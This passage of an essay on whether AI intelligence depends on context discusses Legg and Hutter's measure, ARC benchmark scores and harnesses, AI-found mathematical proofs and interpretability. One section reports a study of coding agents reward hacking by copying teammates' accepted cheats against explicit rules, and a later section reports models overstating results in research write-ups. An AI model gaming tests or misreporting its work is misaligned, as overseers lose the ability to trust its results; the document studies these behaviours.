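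They then argue that such a character could have beliefs and desires if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. This test excludes some characters. In their example, two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons* act out a ruthless queen and a bard. We can predict the game by asking what the queen wants, but the players' own minds explain it more simply, so the queen does not have beliefs and desires of her own.

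A critic could treat the language model as another player and dismiss its character for the same reason. That objection works only if the model has its own aims behind the role, and Shanahan's account gives us no reason to assume it does. But this reply leaves Crane's other condition unmet, because a conversation is not an organism. Keeling and Street also leave open whether the characters are conscious.

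The experiments require perspective only in a much less demanding sense. Two conversations can use the same weights but have different dates, users and roles, just as Perry's campers can share a guidebook and disagree about where they are.

### Agents that copy cheating

A model's circumstances can also include other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when software-writing agents see a teammate cheat. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular ones, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

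When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict, but 82% did when it had marked the cheat as accepted.

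Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat works by giving permission or by supplying a method. Permission seems to matter by itself, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with no example to copy, after reading only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A working example also had some effect without any sign of approval, raising the number of lone agents who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

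These results concern conduct more than ability. Passing the faulty test did not show that an agent was a better programmer, since correct code had to fail it. Agents could still submit correct code or report the fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This behavior may reflect differences in training, but the ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

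A situated theorist could object that conduct and ability are not fully separate, because working in a team includes learning what the team accepts. That is often true of a new employee, but these agents had an explicit rule, and the team's record led them to break it. An abstract theorist can compare them to a competent accountant who joins a dishonest firm and starts falsifying the books.

The influence of the record also faded when the conversation ended. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The weights were the same in every case, so most of the difference depended on what remained in the context window.

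## Two attempts to measure intelligence apart from context

A model's score with one prompt, harness or team of agents can be a poor guide to its score with another. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for intelligence avoids relying on any single setting by adding up an agent's results in all of them. François Chollet instead proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, disregarding those it already has.

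### Adding up every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice this after some rounds. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the agent can tell from the reward how well it is doing.

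An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment with bounded rewards that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

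The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. An agent that expects 58 will do badly in most simple environments.

By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have worked would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K exactly. Legg and Joel Veness accept in *An Approximation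 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the formula is a theoretical definition and cannot be used directly to evaluate real agents.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there were only two environments. The table shows how two agents do in each, and their overall scores under two sets of weights.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Overall, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Overall, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
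|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

With the first weights, A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, well ahead of B. With the second weights, B is ahead, although neither agent has changed. Changing the weights therefore matters more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not which of two rooms is warmer.

The weights in the formula depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer for which the programs are written. As with programming languages, a machine with a built-in command for chess makes the chess program short, which gives chess a large weight. Each bit removed from a program doubles the weight, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 fit a machine on which the first environment's program is two bits shorter than the second's. If the first program were instead one bit longer, the weights would be 1/3 and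 2/3, and B would score higher, by 0.60 to 0.37.

Legg and Hutter thought the choice of universal machine mattered little. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine lengthens a program by at most the length of the translator, which they expected to be short for reasonable machines. But each bit added to K halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

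Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking of agents almost completely. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. For any version of AIXI, some machine gives it a score near 0 while other agents score near 1.

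The proof about AIXI uses an environment that never gives reward again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI chooses, but gives full reward after any other first action. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The proof for the idle agent uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something and then never gives reward again.

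The weights would not matter if one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when the sum includes all computable environments. If one agent does better in some environment, there is a second environment that matches the first until the two agents act differently, then rewards only the agent that did worse in the first.

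Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the calculation has no solution. Allowing only machines with a short translator to some trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

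The formula was supposed to remove context, but choosing how much weight to give each environment is still a choice of context. This doesn't establish the constitution claim, because how well an agent would do in each environment depends on the agent and that environment, and the weights affect only the total. Someone who believes in a single universal intelligence could say that the real world supplies the right weights. The score would then measure how well an agent suits our world, which a situated theorist could accept.

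The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997, seem to support the same point. They show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose an agent sees the first digit of a two-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and must guess the second. Guessing the same digit is right for 00 and 11, and guessing the other digit is right for 01 and 10. If all four sequences are equally likely, neither strategy is better.

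These theorems add a general reason why no learner can beat another without some assumption about which problems are likely. They do not rule out general intelligence, because our world is not an equal mixture of all possible patterns. They also do not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's formula, whose weights are unequal by design. For that formula, Leike and Hutter show that a preference for simplicity is not enough to determine the ranking.

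### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses its knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the first has learned more efficiently.

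This comparison works only if the tester knows what each learner started with. The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) therefore assume only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, simple counting, and basic geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles require no language or general knowledge.

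Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The task is to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the original puzzles, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area completely surrounded by green lines is yellow.

Most people see at once which areas are surrounded. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, such as 0 for black and 3 for green. In a grid 20 squares wide, two squares that touch vertically are 20 digits apart in the text, so even the outline of a shape is harder to find. In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 easy ARC puzzles in text form, and nearly twice as many when another program first described the objects in the grid. The same core knowledge is therefore easier to use in one format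 than in another, and the test does not give people and models quite the same task.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some of the material hidden so that developers cannot train on it. The table gives results on hidden material.

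| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual competition | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual competition | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
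| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December 2026 results, in which Yi-Chia Chen's winning system was one of four to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2. All the winning systems can run offline.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the principle that intelligence involves solving problems efficiently. Cost is an imperfect measure of efficiency, since it also depends on the price of chips and electricity. Some solutions are cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the puzzles themselves, without the answers to the test items. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*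 presents a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The program searches for a rule using pattern-matchers based on core knowledge.

These programs could not write a letter or plan a trip, so a moderate ARC score does not require anything like general intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already raised this problem with giving machines IQ tests. Using these tests means assuming that the test-taker is more than a collection of methods for answering IQ questions, which is safe for people but not for computers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that many ARC systems rely on artificially expanded training data or assumptions that their designers built in. Chollet's definition would discount this help, but an ARC score does not.

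### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions. At each step, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that static puzzles did not test exploration, planning, memory or working out what the goal is. Legg and Hutter criticised static tests similarly, arguing that success in the world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

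The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are playing for the first time. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human baseline is 10 actions and an agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. An agent could therefore finish every level of every game and still score 1% overall, so the very low results of early 2026 do not show what share of the levels the models finished. Squaring the ratio and counting every game equally are also choices about weights, like those in Legg and Hutter's formula, though much easier to inspect.

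ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores at four levels of reasoning effort, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

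| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Medium effort with the adapter was cheaper and far more successful than maximum effort without it. In its best run, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, much as Vera and Simon would have expected an intelligent system to do.

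The gap between the harnesses is much larger than any Arjmandi found for programming. A likely reason is that a coding agent can reread the files it has changed, whereas the rules of an unfamiliar game are not written down. A player that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again from whatever notes it kept.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the benchmark after solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories tripled its score. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

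Another harness produced an even larger change. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.33% on the public games, but scored 95.35% with this harness. This comparison somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They also gave the models a good general method for investigating a game, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition.

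An abstract theorist can argue that the standard harness hides the models' ability, just as a test that made people forget their reasoning after every move would hide theirs. A situated theorist can answer that no harness is neutral, since one that suits a particular company's model may give it help that others lack. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, but the size of the differences depends on the choice of harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon in both settings, but its lead shrank from about 20 points in the standard harness (70.3% to 49.8%) to less than 3 with adapters (100% to 97.5%).

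ARC's designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each version begins by exaggerating how far machines are behind. When machines catch up, the designers look for new tasks. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding what AI still lacks, and ARC Prize describes the aim as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-like general intelligence. But the same method could make people look unintelligent if someone collected tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

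### One scale or many

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any method could produce a single scale that isn't arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they point out that there is no definitive list of goals and environments, or correct set of weights for them. For any formula that gives a system one score, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

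They add that people also depend on very particular surroundings. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, but we don't conclude that people are unintelligent. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. On their view, one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high IQ score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either.

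Tim Crane goes further in his interview with Arnold. He thinks "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", that we apply to how well someone thinks or acts. Someone who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. Scientists can study particular mental capacities, but he denies that intelligence is a further thing for them to discover, or that there is a scale of it with philosophers at the top and bacteria at the bottom.

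Evaluative words can still support useful measurements. Decathlon officials convert times and distances into points using a table they could have drawn up differently. An athlete with a very high total is probably a good runner and a good jumper, even though nobody thinks the total measures a hidden substance. A score for intelligence could be useful in the same way if abilities tend to be correlated.

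Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but that this is not true of AI. AI systems can also score well for reasons other than the skill being tested. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. A network that classified skin lesions accurately had partly learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell wants researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

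Scores on ARC once seemed a clear example of unevenness. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* noted that language models scored over 90% in many subjects on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that broad knowledge and flexible reasoning are "orthogonal challenges", meaning independent of each other. The scores don't show this, because a class might average 90% in spelling and 20% in algebra even if the best spellers were also the best at algebra. To find out whether two abilities are independent, researchers have to compare many systems on both.

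Studies that compare language models across many tests find strong correlations between their scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three underlying factors accounted for 82% of the variation. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one weighted combination of scores on standard benchmarks captured about 80% of the variation between models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses less information when abilities correlate more strongly. If one number can capture about 80% of the variation, it loses much less than their argument might suggest, at least for these models and tests.

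The correlations do not show that one ability produces all the scores. Larger models with more training data tend to improve at almost everything, much as expensive cars tend to be both faster and quieter without any single part causing both. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that people's test scores would correlate even without a general ability if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. The correlations are also compatible with Mitchell's view, because a model that does well on mathematics tests overall can still fail when a problem includes an irrelevant detail, such as the small size of five kiwis.

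The exchange between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025 was partly about the same question. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. Hassabis replied that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. In his view, a brain is general because its design could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but thought this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

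LeCun and Hassabis therefore agreed about what is possible in principle and disagreed about whether it should be called "general". Chollet's emphasis on efficiency favours LeCun, since a system that needs a billion years to solve a problem has not usefully solved it. But Hassabis's position only requires that people learn efficiently across the wide range of problems that come up in our world, including some, such as chess, that evolution did not prepare them for.

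Correlated benchmark scores are only limited evidence against the constitution claim, because most of the tests in those studies gave written questions to models without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, much lower than its mathematics results would suggest. But it did far better once the harness preserved its reasoning, so much of that gap came from how the researchers ran the test rather than from separate abilities in the weights.

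## New mathematical proofs and concepts shared across languages

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence for the abstract view. A model might have memorised the answer to a benchmark question, but it cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, because nobody knew it. A correct proof is also correct wherever anyone reads it.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

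A grid gives more pairs at unit distance if the unit is longer than the gap between neighbours. The number 25 equals 5² + 0² and also 3² + 4², so in a large grid of whole-number coordinates, most points have twelve others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 6n pairs among n points. Larger grids allow lengths whose squares can be written as such sums in more ways, and Erdős used them to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1 as n grows.

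In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Although 0.014 is small, the extra term in Erdős's formula eventually falls below any fixed positive number as n grows.

Erdős's grid points can be read as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and used lengths built from more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of larger and larger number systems. The numbers in each system form a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, and many of them have size 1. Adding one of these to a grid point gives another grid point. When the grid is projected onto a plane, the two points are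 exactly one unit apart. The model used a theory from the 1960s to show that systems with enough numbers of size 1 exist.

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues report in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the proof in one attempt, and that people then improved the wording using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, and nine of them wrote a shorter version. Sawin noticed, for example, that a single prime was enough where the model had used several.

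### A faster method that nobody can use

The other result concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which is about a million billion for 50 variables. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps still grows exponentially with n for any method. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

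In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by a model. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the time OpenAI's method needs. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n plays the part of c, and it shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

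| Number of variables | Fraction multiplying n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2^256 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2^65,536 | 16/256 = 0.0625 |

No computer could hold a puzzle of either of the two larger sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. So nobody could have discovered its advantage by practising on real puzzles. This is a serious problem for the view that knowledge stays close to the situations where people use it.

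According to the page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. That is far longer than the million-token texts in the long-context tests, so a harness probably carried results from one context window to another. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

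Both companies also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify that every step follows from accepted rules. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Szeider checked OpenAI's version and found that it correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, two researchers posted simpler proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

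Many other results appeared around the same time. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

### Mathematics as a practice

People do mathematics together, using a common notation, a literature, lists of problems and standards for accepting a proof. Most of this was in the models' training data, and some of it was available while they worked. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof to earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of these colleagues, complains that the model's paper did not properly credit that work.

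Social circumstances also mattered. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a second team, which used AI to solve related problems, both relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba.

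None of this distinguishes models from people. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that is already known. Situated theorists can agree, since they think human mathematicians also depend on their practice. A more useful test is whether the models can go beyond what the practice prepared them for. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view on which language models mostly interpolate, meaning that they succeed mostly on problems similar to their training examples and are unreliable elsewhere.

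In the unit distance problem, the practice misled mathematicians. Most experts believed the conjecture, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did try, and considered using larger and larger number systems, but found the idea too daunting. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because any single number system gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, suspects that specialisation also kept people from seeing the answer.

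The model's success is strong evidence against the organisation claim. It transferred methods mainly from algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane, where few people expected them to work, although mathematicians had already used similar number systems to design codes and pack spheres. Still, the model combined ideas from distant parts of the literature, whereas the earlier GPT-3 could not even reverse a sentence it had learned in Berglund's experiment.

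How new was the combination? Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Gowers suggests a way to measure this. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof from k bits of hints in time t. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences of k bits, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like 2ᵏ + t. For the unit distance proof, he imagines these hints:

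- look for a counterexample
- generalise the best known construction
- try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small

The list might need more items, but he guesses that it would still be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated 2010s proof of a related conjecture would have needed a longer one.

Whether a hint is short or long depends on what the expert already knows. This measure therefore depends on the choice of experts, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine, and that dependence caused trouble for the formula. A proof that is easy for a number theorist with a few hints might be too hard for a geometer with the same hints. Wood thinks that if the nine mathematicians had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the one the model found.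 She also thinks nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. The model already had their different kinds of knowledge in one set of weights.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Ordinary proofs rely on shared habits, because authors leave out steps that every trained reader finds obvious. Lean requires those steps. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes an argument in which a computer has to compare strings of 0s and 1s digit by digit and combine the answers. No author would bother to prove that a computer can do this quickly, but proving it fully in Lean is very laborious. A proof that passes Lean therefore depends unusually little on what its readers take for granted, although people built Lean and chose the definitions.

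A proof can pass Lean and still be hard to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the Lean proof of another OpenAI result gives him no understanding. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls that as a graduate student he checked every step of a difficult manuscript but "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof.

When a model proves a theorem, the theorem is true and the model found the argument, even if nobody can explain or use the proof. People who think of knowing as taking part in a practice would say such a proof is not yet mathematical knowledge. Their objection is about what mathematicians gain from the result, not about the ability that produced it.

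### Research that needs experiments

Models have done much worse at some other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

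An obvious explanation is that mathematics has a well-specified goal. A proof either establishes the theorem or does not, whereas an agent with an open research question must judge what counts as a good answer. This explanation fits Kirgis and colleagues' study. It also fits the situated view, because researchers learn much of that judgement from colleagues, reviewers and failed projects.

It fits Epoch AI's experiment less well, since the aim there was to improve a result the researchers could measure. The difficulty of getting feedback may matter more. A model can find a mistake in a proof by reasoning through it, but it can't determine how well a training method works without running it, which takes time and money and gives a noisy answer. Missing information was only part of the problem, since two newer models that already had information about the human method did better but still did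 not fully solve the task.

Feedback also limits how far a model can go wrong unnoticed. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' write-ups overstated their results. Lean would reject a proof that didn't establish its stated theorem, but no program can do the same for a research report. Wood warns that even in mathematics, it is often easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

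Selection also explains part of the contrast. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received for the October release, and the failures attracted little attention. If agents succeeded on one research question in ten, they would fail two out of two 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. However, people had not been able to solve the mathematical problems, whereas human researchers had already worked on the questions the agents failed to answer.

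The models differed too. Axios reports that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would give the same model both kinds of task, with similar amounts of computing and equally quick feedback.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Proofs are evidence about what a model can do. Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether its concepts are tied to the contexts where it learned them, and comparing languages is a convenient way to test this. A model that learned "small" from English books and "petit" from French ones might store two separate concepts or one that both words activate.

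In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Individual units in a neural network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of Claude's. Most of its units, called features, are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to the answer.

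Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features represented the language and determined whether the answer came out as "big", "grand" or "大". To check that these features caused the answer, the researchers changed them while the model was running. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms made the model give a word similar to "small" in each language. Replacing smallness with heat made it give a word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

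The researchers also compared which features were active when the model read the same paragraphs in different languages. The features overlapped most in the middle layers, while those in the first and last layers were more language-specific. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

This is what we would expect if the abstract view were right, and it is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the organisation claim. The evidence has limits, though. The shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to words in other languages, so the common concepts were not entirely neutral between languages. The readable network only approximates the original, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Words such as "small" also have close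 equivalents in many languages, while legal terms and forms of address often do not. And a feature shared across languages can still mix concepts, as when models' representations of validity overlap with those of plausibility.

### Do different models learn the same concepts?

If concepts depend more on the world than on how a system learned them, different models should form similar ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models' representations converge as the models improve, even when one model learned from text and another from pictures. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

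To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. Suppose two of a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a harbour are also among a language model's ten nearest neighbours for its caption. The score for that item is 2/10, or 0.2. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. The researchers left open whether this showed real agreement obscured by noise or a large remaining difference.

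*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) supported a version of the hypothesis for text. Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's vectors into another's without ever showing it both models' vectors for the same text. The translated vectors were often very close to the correct ones, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92. This would be impossible if the models arranged their concepts in unrelated ways.

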